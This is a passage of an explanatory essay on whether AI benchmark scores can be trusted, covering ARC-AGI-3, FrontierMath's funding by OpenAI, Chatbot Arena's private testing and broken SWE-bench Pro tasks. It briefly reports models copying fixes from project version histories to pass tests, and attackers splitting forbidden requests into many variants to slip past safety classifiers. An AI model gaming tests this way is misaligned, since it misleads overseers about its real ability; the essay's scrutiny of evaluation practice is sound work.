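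The new version has 25 public games, 55 semi-private ones and 55 fully private ones. In ARC-AGI-2, public tasks outnumbered private ones by roughly ten to one. The public games also leave out many of the mechanics in the hidden games, so a model trained on thousands of imitations of the public set still encounters unfamiliar rules in the real test.

ARC Prize also checked that the games differed from one another. It considered two games too similar if a single program could solve both and was at least 50% shorter than two separate programs combined. For example, if two games took 100 lines each to solve separately, a 90-line program that solved both would show that they were too similar.

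The change of format exposed a weakness that the earlier versions could not have revealed, however secret their tasks were, because those tasks did not require a model to explore. ARC Prize's *Anthropic Opus 4.8 is new SOTA on ARC-AGI-3* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.8 scored up to 92.5% on ARC-AGI-1 and 72.1% on ARC-AGI-2, but only 1.5% on ARC-AGI-3.

The scoring rule explains part of that low figure. For each level, ARC Prize divides a human baseline number of moves by the model's number and squares the result. A model that needs twice as many moves as the baseline gets 25% for that level, and one that needs five times as many gets 4%. ARC Prize stops an attempt at about five times the baseline. Later levels also count for more. In a game with five levels, a model that solved only the first three, using twice the human number of moves on each, would score 10%.

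### Harnesses built for particular games

A harness is the software that feeds a model tasks during a test and manages its memory and tools. A good harness can greatly raise a model's score. Chollet and colleagues verified that one built by the firm Poetiq raised the score of Google's Gemini 3 Pro on ARC-AGI-2 from 31% to 54%, while the cost per task rose from $0.81 to $31.

Before launching ARC-AGI-3, ARC Prize hired researchers to build harnesses around three public games, then tested them on the full public set, which the researchers had not seen. In a variant of one game, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0% without a harness and 97.1% with one from Duke University that let it run code to search its record of past moves. In another game, it scored 0% with or without the harness. ARC Prize concluded that these harnesses don't carry over to unseen games and kept them off its official leaderboard.

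The published example only partly supports this conclusion. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* describes the game with the 97.1% score as already known. But that game isn't among the three that ARC Prize lists as targets, so the Duke harness may have carried over to at least one new game and failed on another.

ARC Prize released a harness that scores 100% on every public game by replaying moves that people had made. Because public scores can be obtained this way, ARC Prize excludes them from its official leaderboard.

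### From 0.5% to 100% in eight months

| Date (2026) | Model | Score on the semi-private games | Test conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.50% | Original prompt, revised scoring |
| Spring | GPT-5.5 | 0.43% | Original prompt |
| June | Claude Opus 4.8 | 1.5% | Revised prompt |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | Revised prompt |
| July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% | "High" reasoning setting |
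| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | Standard harness |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 99.9% | OpenAI's own memory features |
| November | GPT-6.2 | 100.00% | Harness not stated |

Test conditions varied across these scores. At launch, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview had the best published score, 0.37%, and Opus 4.6 had 0.25%. ARC Prize then made the human baseline easier to match, and its April paper lists the unchanged Opus 4.6 at 0.50%.

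ARC Prize also changed the prompt. In June it reported that the original wording had led GPT and Gemini models to reply with only a move. Models remembered only what they had written in their replies, so these models carried almost nothing from one turn to the next. ARC Prize kept the scores of the six models it had already tested because retesting them would have cost about $40,000. *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* gives GPT-5.5 a score of 0.43%, and part of the rise from there to GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8% may come from the new prompt.

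OpenAI complained that the official harness still held its models back by discarding their private reasoning after every move. For *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), OpenAI kept that reasoning between moves and used compaction, which summarises older material when a conversation gets too long. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* compares the resulting score of 38.3% with the official 7.8%. That would be nearly a fivefold rise, but OpenAI claims only a tripling. OpenAI may have compared two runs on the public games, which it can play without ARC Prize's involvement. If so, the 38.3% is not comparable with any score in the table.

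Chollet accepted much of the complaint. He still ruled out harnesses made for ARC-AGI, but he did not object to general settings that any customer can switch on, as long as ARC Prize clearly reports them and their cost. He conceded that this could make comparisons between companies less equal.

ARC Prize has since used two harnesses. The standard one gives every model the same minimal interface and lets it keep only the notes it chooses to write. The other, called the Provider Adapter, uses the memory features that the model's developer designed. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the model scored 62.7% with the standard harness and 99.9% with the Provider Adapter.

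With the standard harness, Astra's score also depended heavily on how much reasoning ARC Prize allowed it, from 17.5% at the low setting to 62.7% at the maximum. With OpenAI's features, it never fell below 96.7%, even with reasoning effort set to none. Oddly, Astra scored 35.2% at that setting with the standard harness, about twice its score at the low setting. ARC Prize makes only one run per setting, so a single figure from the standard harness deserves some caution.

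The 62.7% is more useful for comparing companies, and the 99.9% for a customer who will turn on OpenAI's memory features. Comparing the 99.9% with Opus 5's 30.2% would mix the difference between the models with the difference between the harnesses. ARC Prize's results table makes this mistake easy, because it lists GPT-6 at 99.95% and later models at up to 100% without naming the harness.

ARC-AGI-3 challenged the strongest models for about six months, half the usual time between versions. It still distinguishes among other models. Inkling 2 Small, a November model from Thinking Machines, scored 81.7% on ARC-AGI-2 and 2.55% on ARC-AGI-3. ARC Prize regards Astra's result as real progress but does not claim it has general intelligence, since the games have fixed rules and definite goals.

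The hidden games also become less secret as models get better at them. A weak model reaches only the opening levels, because each level starts only after the player finishes the one before. By the time a model completes a game, its developer's server has received every level. Between July and November 2026, ARC Prize listed ARC-AGI-3 scores for 19 entries from eight developers, and Astra alone took the semi-private test at least 12 times.

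### Two explanations of Claude Opus 5's gain

Anthropic's best official score on ARC-AGI-3 rose from 1.5% to 30.2% in less than two months. ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) credits the gain to strong logical reasoning and reports that the model completed five public games no model had beaten before.

The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* raises another possibility, that Anthropic trained Opus 5 on games similar to the hidden ones without seeing them, since it developed the model after the format of ARC-AGI-3 became public. Anthropic has not explained the gain. The timing is weaker evidence than it looks, because ARC Prize released three preview games in July 2025 that developers of earlier models could also have imitated.

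Guanghan Ning, who runs Witness, a private benchmark of interactive puzzle games, tested Opus 5 on games that Anthropic had less reason to prepare for. Opus 5 scored 43.4, statistically level with Claude Fable 5 and with Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Its lead over Opus 4.8 was far smaller than on ARC-AGI-3. Opus 5 stated the hidden rules of a puzzle with common mechanics before making its first move, but it did worse than Opus 4.8 in a game that combined rules in a less familiar way. Ning said this pattern fits training on the genre, though Witness can't show what data Anthropic used.

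Greg Kamradt, the president of ARC Prize, replied that the results don't rule out a broader gain in reasoning. He argued that Opus 5's result on the unusual game might be an isolated lapse, since Opus 4.8 also beat it on some ARC-AGI-3 games despite scoring far lower overall. The conventional puzzle may not have tested novelty. Ning later clarified that Opus 5 had improved on Witness as a whole, but much less than on ARC-AGI-3.

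Both men accept that some of the gain was general, but they disagree about how much. ARC-AGI-3's scoring rule would exaggerate the gain even if Anthropic had never trained on similar games. A model that solves the same levels in half as many moves can quadruple its score, while the same improvement might add a few points on another benchmark.

Scores for each hidden game would show whether Opus 5 improved mainly on familiar mechanics, but Stanford AIMS Lab's *ARC-AGI-3* notes that ARC Prize publishes game-by-game results only for the 25 public games. For now, the Witness comparison is a good reason to doubt that Opus 5's reasoning improved as much as the jump to 30.2% suggests, but it is too small to show that Anthropic trained for the test.

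### Claude Fable 5 and the 30-day rule

In June 2026 Anthropic released a model on terms that conflicted with ARC Prize's policy. According to InfoQ's *Anthropic Releases and Temporarily Suspends Claude Fable 5*, the company kept all prompts and outputs for 30 days and offered no zero-retention option. Anthropic said its safety classifiers, which look for misuse, had to compare many requests to detect some attacks. For example, an attacker might send hundreds of versions of a forbidden request, each of which might look harmless alone, until one gets through. Anthropic promised not to train on the stored material and to delete it after 30 days, unless a safety investigation or legal duty required it to keep some.

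ARC Prize declined to run its verified tests on Fable 5. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that ARC Prize said it would publish results if it could test the model without handing over the questions. Microsoft had a similar objection and removed Fable 5 from the models its own staff could choose in Copilot. A US government export directive also forced the model offline for a time, within three days of its release. When OpenAI released GPT-5.6 in July, Alberto's *OpenAI GPT-5.6* still described Fable as awaiting its ARC-AGI-3 test.

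ARC Prize eventually tested Fable 5. In its results table, it lists the model at 98.5% on ARC-AGI-1 and 89.2% on ARC-AGI-2, with no score for ARC-AGI-3, without explaining how the two sides settled the retention question. Anthropic may have made an exception, or ARC Prize may have allowed the older tasks to be stored because they were no longer very secret, and withheld the newer games.

The missing score fits the second explanation only loosely. In late July, The Decoder cited an ARC Prize figure of around 20% on ARC-AGI-3 for "Fable-class" models, so some kind of testing had happened. Claude Opus 5.5 also has no ARC-AGI-3 score in the table. By November, ARC Prize had scored a successor, Fable 5.2, at 97.72% on ARC-AGI-3.

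Anthropic stored prompts to catch misuse, and ARC Prize objected because storing them could spoil the test. Any curator who sends secret questions to a company's server may face the same conflict. The curator also has to trust what the company says about which model is answering. Anthropic's classifiers blocked some prompts to Fable 5, and testers could let the weaker Opus 4.8 answer those instead. On a set of graduate-level science questions, the testing firm Vals AI recorded 93.18% when Opus 4.8 answered the blocked questions and 55.56% when refusals counted as failures.

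### Conflicting statements about difficulty and cost

ARC Prize has contradicted itself about which ARC-AGI-3 games are harder. Its April 2026 paper describes the private games as much harder for both people and AI. In June it gave the same explanation for Opus 4.8 scoring 4.9% on the public games and 1.4% on the semi-private ones (the thread's headline gives 1.5%). But in the November version of its testing policy, ARC Prize says the public games are harder and that it expects higher scores on the semi-private set.

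ARC Prize gives no reason for the reversal. The policy may contain a mistake, or stronger models may have found the hidden games easier. The July results offer slight evidence for the second explanation. Models had beaten only six of the 25 public games by then, while Opus 5 scored 30.2% on the hidden ones. The two figures aren't directly comparable, since the score gives credit for unfinished games and deducts it for wasted moves.

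Whether the hidden games are harder or easier than the public ones matters to anyone using the scores to look for leaks. Suppose a model scores 60% on the public games and 70% on the hidden ones. That result is suspicious if the hidden games are harder, but it is what ARC Prize expects if they are easier. The model would pass under the 15-point limit in either case, as would a system that scored 15% on the public games and 1% on the hidden ones.

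The policy on cost doesn't match practice either. ARC Prize says that no single semi-private run can exceed $10,000. Opus 4.8 went over that amount in June, and ARC Prize announced a firm spending limit for each game. Yet the 12 runs it published for GPT-6 Astra in September cost between $17,332 and $49,791 each, for a total of about $359,000.

ARC Prize has not explained this, but one possible explanation is that the cap applies to what it actually spends. Its accounting rules have it report costs at retail prices, but it accepts free credits from the companies whose models it tests, so its own bill may be well below the published figure. If the cap works this way, a thorough test of an expensive model would depend on free credits from the company that made it.

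## Who holds the questions in private leaderboards, and who can check them

A curator needs people to write the questions, money to pay them, and access to the models. AI companies can provide all three, so a curator can easily come to depend on the companies whose models it tests. Secret questions make this dependence harder to judge because outsiders see only the scores.

Epoch AI, a research organisation that measures AI progress, has faced both difficulties with FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems it announced in November 2024. Its published accounts of them show how a private leaderboard works in practice.

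### How Epoch AI tests a model on FrontierMath

Expert mathematicians write and vet the problems. A specialist typically needs several hours to solve one, and the hardest take several days. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)*, the version released in June 2026 has 338 problems, 12 of them public. Epoch's scores normally cover the other 326, and a test runs like this:

1. Epoch sends each problem to the model, usually through the developer's own online service.
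2. The model can reason at length and run Python code. If it uses 660,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) without answering, Epoch's software forces it to submit something.
3. The model hands in a short program that returns its answer, and a grading program compares the result with the stored answer.
4. A correct answer earns one point and anything else earns zero, whatever the quality of the reasoning.
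5. Epoch publishes the score. Readers can inspect full records of the model's work on the public problems.

Epoch runs the tests itself, so it can keep conditions fairly constant. Developers who test their own models do so under different conditions. On SWE-bench Verified, a public set of 500 software repair tasks, OpenAI reported scores on 477 tasks, while Anthropic used all 500 for most of its later models.

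The private problems still reach most developers' servers. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* describes one way around this. For data security, Epoch ran a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek on servers run by another firm, Fireworks, which it could do because DeepSeek lets other firms host its models. But the connection failed so often that Epoch tested a random 100 problems instead of all 290 in the main private set. For a model that solves half the problems, this raises the standard error from 2.9 percentage points to 5.

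Epoch also accepts money from companies whose models it tests. xAI paid it to evaluate Grok 4 and supplied computing credits. Epoch says it signed no confidentiality agreement and publishes every result. Grok 4 solved only one of the 48 private problems in Tier 4, the hardest group. Epoch published that score, which is some evidence of its independence. The score is a rather poor measure of Grok 4, though, because connection errors affected another eight problems, which Epoch generally had to mark wrong. The true figure might have been as high as nine.

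### What OpenAI owned and what it could see

When Epoch announced FrontierMath, it did not say that OpenAI had paid for it. In December 2024, OpenAI announced that its new model o3 had solved about 25% of the problems, when the previous best was 2%. Epoch disclosed the funding around the same time, but said nothing yet about who owned the questions. Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*, from January 2025, finally set out the terms:

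- OpenAI commissioned 300 problems and owned them.
- It could see both the problems and the solutions, except for a set of 50 whose solutions Epoch would keep back.
- Epoch could test any company's models and publish the results, but it needed OpenAI's written permission to share the questions and answers with anyone else.
- Epoch had also needed OpenAI's permission to reveal that OpenAI was involved.

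The 50-problem holdout was still unfinished when Epoch published these terms, so nobody could have used it to check o3's score. OpenAI ran its test without Epoch, used an earlier set of 180 problems, and may have given the model more computing time than Epoch would have. Epoch's project lead said Epoch could not vouch for the result until it had tested the model on the holdout.

Epoch acknowledges, in a statement quoted in *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, that OpenAI's promise not to train on the problems was only verbal. OpenAI's side also denied using any FrontierMath data to guide the development of o3. The Decoder reports that more than 60 of the mathematicians who wrote the problems had signed agreements to keep them confidential, and that most believed only Epoch would use their work. Epoch has apologised for not pushing harder to tell them about OpenAI's involvement.

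Branford and Kraft go further and argue that such a deal invalidates evaluation itself, which is too strong, since there is no evidence that OpenAI broke its promise. But OpenAI could have gained an advantage without training on the problems. Its competitors had to wait for Epoch to score their models, while OpenAI had some 250 problems with solutions and could use them to score as many versions of a model as it liked and release the best one, or to study which kinds of problem its models kept failing.

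The holdout is a fairly weak check on this. If a model would solve half of the problems in both groups without any unfair advantage, and one group has 250 problems and the other 50, its two scores would typically differ by about 7.7 points by chance. Epoch would need to see a gap of about 15 points to be reasonably confident that the difference wasn't luck, and a developer could raise its score a good deal without producing a gap that large.

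OpenAI also received the wording of the holdout problems. It could in principle have hired mathematicians to solve them, or asked a model each question many times and kept the most common answer. Withholding the wording as well would only have delayed this, because the problems would reach OpenAI's servers the first time Epoch tested an OpenAI model on them.

Ownership raises similar questions at Scale AI, which supplies training data to AI developers. Scale released SWE-bench Pro, according to *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* by the Center for AI Safety (CAIS). Scale also helped CAIS create Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions, some of which the two organisations withhold. Meta, which develops its own models, holds a large stake in Scale. The stake doesn't show that Scale has favoured Meta or passed it any questions. But competitors can't rule that out from the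 scores, so they need to know which staff and shareholders can see the withheld questions.

### Choosing among 27 models on Chatbot Arena

Chatbot Arena, a popular public ranking of AI models, gets its questions from users rather than from a secret set. Anyone can type a prompt, compare answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. The operator, LMArena (now called Arena), turns the votes into scores with the Bradley–Terry model, which estimates each competitor's strength from its wins and losses and its opponents' strength. On the operator's scale, a 17-point lead means winning about 52% of votes, and a 38-point lead about 55%.

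Visitors write new prompts every day, so there is no fixed answer key to leak. Developers, however, can keep some of their testing secret. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, found that some companies were testing many unnamed versions of a model at once and could withdraw any they didn't want to publish. Between January and March 2025, they counted 27 such versions from Meta and 10 from Google on the main leaderboard, another 16 from Meta on the leaderboard for images, and none from academic laboratories.

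To see how much this could help, Singh and colleagues entered two identical copies of a small model without telling the operator. The copies scored 1069 and 1052, with four other models ranked between them. They also entered two different versions of a larger model that had both looked good enough to release. These scored 1097 and 1059, with nine models between them, though the margins of error overlapped.

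The identical copies give a rough idea of how much luck alone can raise the best score. Each score had a margin of about 20 points either way, which implies a standard deviation of about 10. The best of 27 equally good versions would then score about 20 points too high on average. If the versions differed in quality, their scores would spread out more and the gain could be larger. Singh and colleagues simulated that case but describe the result inconsistently. They report a gain of about 100 points from testing 10 versions in one place, and about 50 points from testing 20 in another.

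The operator replied that it publishes a score only for the model a company releases and that it tries to meet every developer's request for private testing. The programmer Simon Willison objected that this avoids the main complaint, because the company can decide which model to release after seeing all the scores.

LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* argues that selection bias soon disappears as people vote on the released model. It also promises that if a company tests more than 10 versions at once, LMArena will label the score "provisional" until 2,000 fresh votes have come in.

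This is a good answer to the problem of luck. If a version scores 20 points too high on 2,000 votes before release, adding 2,000 fresh votes to the old ones leaves about half of the excess, and adding 8,000 leaves only about four points. A score based on the fresh votes alone would not have this excess. The limit is generous, though, because the best of 10 equal versions would still score about 15 points too high and would get no label.

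Fresh votes can't remove the advantage a company gains by releasing the version that the Arena's visitors like best. If visitors prefer long, cheerful answers, a company with 27 versions can release the longest and most cheerful one, and new voters will keep preferring it. Whether that counts as gaming depends on how well the visitors represent the people who will use the model.

Meta seems to have gone further with Llama 4. In a statement reproduced by Willison (2025), LMArena said that the version on its leaderboard was customised to appeal to human voters and that Meta should have made this clearer. LMArena released more than 2,000 of the votes with the competing answers and added the downloadable version to the leaderboard. Its *Leaderboard Policy*, as of September 2025, allows only generally available models.

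Private testing also gives companies data, because a developer that runs its model on its own servers receives the visitor's prompt from each of the model's contests. When Singh and colleagues went from one test version to three, their share of prompts rose from 5.9% to 19.4%. They estimate that OpenAI and Google each received about a fifth of the Arena's data, while 83 models with downloadable weights together received 29.7%. Companies whose models ran on someone else's servers often had to ask for their data and could get only 20% of it.

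Singh and colleagues measured how much Arena data helped by training versions of a small model with the same total amount of training but different shares of that data. The version trained without Arena data won 23.5% of its contests on ArenaHard, an automated test whose results closely follow the Arena's, while the version trained with 70% Arena data won 49.9%. The data helped little on other tasks, which suggests overfitting. The experiment shows that companies could benefit from training on Arena data, but not that any of them did.

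The researchers disclose that several of them worked at Cohere, a company that competes on the leaderboard, and that they began the study because one of Cohere's models seemed to appear in too few contests. The operator says the paper contains factual errors, but it had already agreed to make some changes, including clearer labels for models it retires. Singh and colleagues also want it to publish every private score permanently and to limit each company to testing about three versions at a time. Publishing every score would be the most useful of these changes, because readers could see how many versions a company tested to get its best score.

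### Errors nobody outside could find

In May 2026, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* reported that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. The total rose after people checked them, and in June Epoch corrected 135 problems and removed 12, together 42% of the original 350. Of the 50 problems in Tier 4, it corrected 12 and removed seven.

By then, Epoch and several AI companies had been publishing FrontierMath scores for well over a year. Outsiders could not have found most of the errors, because they had never seen the problems. OpenAI was better able to find them, because it owned many of the problems and had the solutions. If a competing developer's model lost a point for a right answer because the stored answer was wrong, the developer would probably never have found out.

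In January 2026, Epoch discovered that its grader had been marking correct answers to one Tier 4 problem as wrong. Regrading raised the scores of five versions of OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.2 by about two percentage points each. Epoch also found a mistake in the wording of one of its public problems, which several models had answered correctly as written. That problem had been public for almost a year, so putting a question online doesn't guarantee that anyone will check it.

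Publication did help with SWE-bench Pro, in which models add features to real software projects and pass if the changed program passes a set of tests. OpenAI recommended it in February 2026, in OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), to replace the older benchmark. In July it withdrew that advice after checking the 731 public tasks. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes the audit:

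1. An automatic filter read the instructions, the tests and the models' attempts, and flagged 286 tasks.
2. AI agents examined each flagged task several times, with access to the software itself. A researcher read their findings and judged 200 tasks, or 27.4% of the set, to be broken.
3. Separately, five experienced software engineers reviewed each flagged task. They judged 249, or 34.1%, to be broken.

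OpenAI's headline estimate is about 30%. The true figure may be higher, because nobody in this process looked closely at the 445 tasks that the filter passed. Readers might doubt OpenAI's motives because it competes on the test, but the tasks are public, and an independent audit quoted in *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse* had already found 15% to 24% of them unsolvable. The auditor reported the problem to the project's maintainers and got no reply.

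Some of the broken tasks lower scores, and others raise them. A model can do good work and still fail when the tests require details the instructions never mention, such as the exact name of a new function, or when the instructions are incomplete or misleading. Other tests are so loose that an unfinished repair passes. The engineers considered this the main fault in 9.4% of all tasks, while the AI agents considered it the main fault in 4.1%.

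If these figures are right, roughly a quarter of the tasks tend to reject good work. A model that failed those tasks and passed all the rest would score 75% to 77%, yet the best reported score was 80.3%. Some of the faulty tasks may be difficult rather than impossible to pass, since a model can sometimes guess the expected name from similar code nearby. Models may also have seen the original solutions. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that Artificial Analysis, a firm that ranks AI models, had already dropped SWE-bench Pro because some models copied fixes from the projects' version histories.

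Scale also keeps a private set of SWE-bench Pro tasks, and models' scores on it can be compared with their scores on the public set. Scale used the same automated method to draw both sets from software projects, so the private tasks probably have many of the same faults. OpenAI's audit did not include the private tasks.

How far secrecy gets in the way depends on the kind of fault:

| Fault | What a checker has to see | Who can see it if the test is private |
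|---|---|---|
| The stored answer is wrong | The question and its answer | The curator, its reviewers and any sponsor with access |
| The question is ambiguous or leaves out a condition | The question | The same people, and a developer whose servers receive the questions, if it is allowed to look |
| The grader rejects good work or accepts bad work | The question, the grading program and some models' attempts | Usually only the curator and its reviewers |
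| The test leaves out a whole subject | A list of everything the test covers | Only the curator and its reviewers, unless they publish the list |

The last row matters most for untested hazards. MLCommons, an industry group, uses hidden prompts in AILuminate, which tests how safely chatbots respond to dangerous requests. A curator of such a test can publish the list of hazards without publishing any prompts. A doctor might then notice that the list omits advice on medicine doses, but can't tell whether the hidden prompts for the listed hazards are any good.

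If a model gives the same strange wrong answer as a secret answer key, the key may have leaked to the model. The match is only a hint, because the model could have independently made the same mistake as the mathematician who wrote the problem.

### Testing without either side seeing the other's secret

Simply running a test on a commercial model can leak the questions to its developer. *TRUCE* (Rajore, Chandran and colleagues, 2024) cites a review of research papers in which 42% may have leaked test material to OpenAI by using GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. The review counted 4.7 million test items from 263 benchmarks.

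A curator can avoid this by running the model on its own machines, but then the developer has to hand over the model. A third party could hold both the model and the questions, but both sides would have to trust it. Rajore and colleagues built a system, also called TRUCE, that supports these arrangements and adds two in which neither side has to reveal its model or questions to anyone.

One of these uses secure hardware, which is a processor with a protected area that even the owner of the machine can't read:

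1. The developer encrypts its model and the curator encrypts its questions, so that only the protected area can unlock them.
2. The processor decrypts both inside that area and runs the test.
3. It releases only the results that the two sides agreed on.

The other method, secure multi-party computation, relies on mathematics. For example, three colleagues can work out their average salary without revealing what anyone earns. Each splits their salary into three random-looking numbers that add up to it, keeps one and gives one to each of the others. Everyone then announces the total of the three numbers they hold. Adding those totals gives the sum of the salaries, which they divide by three. TRUCE uses a similar but far more complicated procedure on the numbers in a model and the words in a question.

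Secure hardware barely slowed the test in Rajore and colleagues' trials. Llama 2, a model with seven billion parameters, took 0.0530 seconds per test item on an ordinary setup, 0.0535 seconds on secure hardware, and 12.3 seconds with the mathematical method. The whole test of 5,153 items takes less than five minutes on secure hardware and about 17 and a half hours with the mathematical method, which also requires the two sides' machines to exchange about 199,000 gigabytes of data.

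Those items were only about 100 tokens long, while FrontierMath allows a model up to a million. At the same speed per token, a single problem that used the full allowance would take about 34 hours with the mathematical method. Today's leading models are also much larger than Llama 2, so this method is too slow for the tests developers now compete on. Secure hardware looks practical, although Rajore and colleagues tried it on small models with short inputs rather than on models that use tools for hours.

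Secure hardware hides the questions from the developer and the model from the curator, as long as nobody breaks into the protected area. Both sides must trust the maker of the processor and the program that runs inside that area. The multi-party method doesn't require trust in a processor, but its fastest versions assume that both sides follow the agreed steps, and both sides must know the model's basic design.

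Neither method shows that the tested model is the one customers will get, or that the questions are any good. The developer also has to agree to take part. Secure hardware could have settled the dispute over Claude Fable 5 only if Anthropic had been willing to let the model run where the company could not store the prompts.

### Fixing the questions in advance and opening them later

Rajore and colleagues also suggest how outsiders could check a secret test. The curator lets an auditor choose 100 questions at random and inspect them, while the rest stay secret. If fewer than 95% of the questions in the test are sound, the chance that all 100 pass is at most 0.95 to the hundredth power, or about 0.6%.

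A much smaller sample would have been enough to expose the errors in FrontierMath. With errors in 42% of the problems, the chance that ten random ones were all sound was about 0.4%. But the auditor would have had to recognise the errors, which might have taken specialists in the right branches of mathematics days or weeks of combined work. OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Pro was also laborious, with five engineers reviewing each of 286 tasks, or 1,430 separate reviews in all.

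A dishonest curator might show the auditor good questions and use bad ones in the test. It could also drop questions after seeing which ones a favoured model failed. Cryptographic commitments make such changes detectable:

1. The curator adds a random string to each question and its answer, and runs the result through a standard formula that produces a short code.
2. It publishes all the codes before any testing begins. Nobody can work back from a code to the question.
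3. Later, it reveals some of the questions with their random strings, and anyone can run the formula and compare the codes.

Suppose the curator publishes 300 codes in January, one for each question, and in December an auditor picks 100 of them to open. Changing even a comma in a question would stop its code from matching, so if all 100 match, the auditor can be sure that those questions existed in January in exactly that form. To show that the curator also used them in the test, Rajore and colleagues propose that secure hardware check the codes before it runs the questions, or that the curator supply a further mathematical proof.

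Commitments don't show whether a question is correct or has leaked. If Epoch had used them, its June 2026 revision would also have left 147 old codes that no longer matched a question in use, which would have looked suspicious unless Epoch explained each change. Epoch could have published new codes with the reasons for the corrections, giving readers a dated record of every change even though they couldn't read the problems.

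Pardasani and Singh (2026), in *Who Verifies the Benchmark?*, apply the same idea to the people or programs that grade answers. An AI model acting as judge scores an answer before receiving the name of the model that wrote it. The judge publishes a code for the score on a blockchain, a shared record that is very hard to alter, and then receives the name and reveals the score. The published code prevents the judge from changing the score after it receives the name.

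Pardasani and Singh's trial of 58 questions offers only thin evidence that some judges gave different scores when they knew the author. They compared 18 pairs of judge and author on factual questions, and one pair showed a significant difference at the 5% level, which is about what chance would produce if the name made no difference. On political and preference questions, where bias seems more likely, two of 18 pairs showed such a difference. Their method doesn't fix the questions in advance, and it can't prove that the judge didn't know the author, because the judge might recognise the style.

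Outside reviewers can read a question and recognize that it makes no sense, which code cannot do. ARC Prize, for example, has a panel of academics oversee its testing. A panel needs members who understand the subject, have no stake in the companies under test, and can keep a secret. Each additional reader could also leak the questions. The public still has to take the panel's word for what it saw, so it helps if the panel publishes how many questions it checked and how many it rejected.

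A curator can let everyone check its questions by publishing them once it has replaced them, as NIST did with its translation test in 2013. If the curator had also published codes computed from them at the start, readers could confirm that models had faced these same questions. But people who relied on the scores would learn about any errors only after the questions were no longer in use.

Retiring questions also means paying for new ones. Epoch reportedly paid mathematicians roughly $300 to $1,000 for contributing to FrontierMath. If that was the fee per problem, replacing a fifth of the current set each year would cost about $20,000 to $68,000 in fees. Reviewing the new problems properly would probably cost more than writing them, and the problems have to get harder as models improve.

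Epoch AI has since tried a test that needs no secret answers. *About FrontierMath* describes a collection of open problems that mathematicians have seriously tried and failed to solve. Working mathematicians propose the problems, an editorial board decides whether they are interesting enough, and a computer must be able to check any solution. Developers can study the problems for as long as they like, because solving one is a real result however it is done. But two models that solve none of the problems both score zero, even if one is much stronger, so the collection can't replace FrontierMath for ranking ordinary models.

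## What the gap between public and private scores shows

The public–private gap is a model's score on published tasks minus its score on comparable unpublished ones. Outsiders can calculate it from the two scores without seeing the private tasks. If a model solves 78% of the published tasks and 70% of the private ones, the gap is 8 points. Developers can train on the published tasks, but they can't train on the private ones as long as the curator keeps them secret. A model that has memorised answers should therefore score higher on the published tasks.

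Memorised answers are only one possible cause of those 8 points, though. Chance, unequal difficulty and selection can each produce a gap as well.

### Telling the causes apart

Chance is the easiest cause to check. With 500 tasks in each half, a model that would solve 70% of all possible tasks typically shows a gap of about 2.9 points in either direction. With 50 tasks in each half, the typical gap is 9.2 points, so chance alone could easily produce a gap of 8.

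If the private tasks are harder than the public ones, even a model that has not been exposed to either set will score lower on the private tasks. A curator can measure this difference in difficulty by testing models before publishing any tasks, or by testing models whose training ended before publication. If one of those models has a gap of 5 points and a newer model has a gap of 8, only the extra 3 points need another explanation, and they may be due to chance.

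A gap can appear when a developer picks a version for its public score, because that version was probably lucky on the public tasks and won't be equally lucky on the private ones. Scoring a version that the developer chose without looking at the public results would show how much of the gap comes from this selection.

A model that trained on the published questions can sometimes reproduce them, which is more direct evidence of contamination than a gap between public and private scores. Training on similar tasks is harder to detect and, as with the first two versions of ARC-AGI, may produce no gap.

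Many older benchmarks have no private test set, so researchers have to write one afterwards. In 2024, Hugh Zhang and colleagues wrote GSM1k, a set of new problems modelled on the school arithmetic benchmark GSM8K, and found that accuracy was lower on the new problems. A replica is rarely exactly as hard as the original, as Recht and colleagues found with their new ImageNet pictures. Randomly splitting one pool of tasks into public and private sets makes the two equally hard on average, though any particular split can still be uneven.

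### MCP-Atlas and the differences between developers

A gap that varies by developer looks more suspicious than one that all models share. *MCP-Atlas* (Bandi, Dumitru and colleagues, 2026) reports such a pattern on 1,000 tasks that require models to use outside software. The tasks run on 36 real services, including web search, GitHub and financial data. The prompt doesn't name the tools, so the model must pick the two to eight it needs from a list of up to 37. An AI judge compares the model's answer with a list of facts it should contain.

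Bandi and colleagues randomly split 1,000 tasks into equal public and private sets and tested 20 models on both. The gap, which is the public score minus the private score, ranged from −0.8 to +9.6 points. It averaged 8.4 points for OpenAI's models, and none of them had a gap below 7. The average was 5.2 for Google's models, 4.8 for Anthropic's and 3.8 for the open-source models. Only one model, Kimi K2.5, did better on the private tasks.

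The researchers treat this pattern as a reason to look further but don't call it evidence of contamination, and their caution seems right. The average gap across the models is roughly 6 points, about twice what chance typically produces for a single model at the average pass rate. Testing 20 models doesn't average out this luck, because all of them were tested on the same two halves. If the random split put easier tasks in the public half, every model would score higher on it. A split that lopsided should occur at most about one time in 20, which is too often to rule out.

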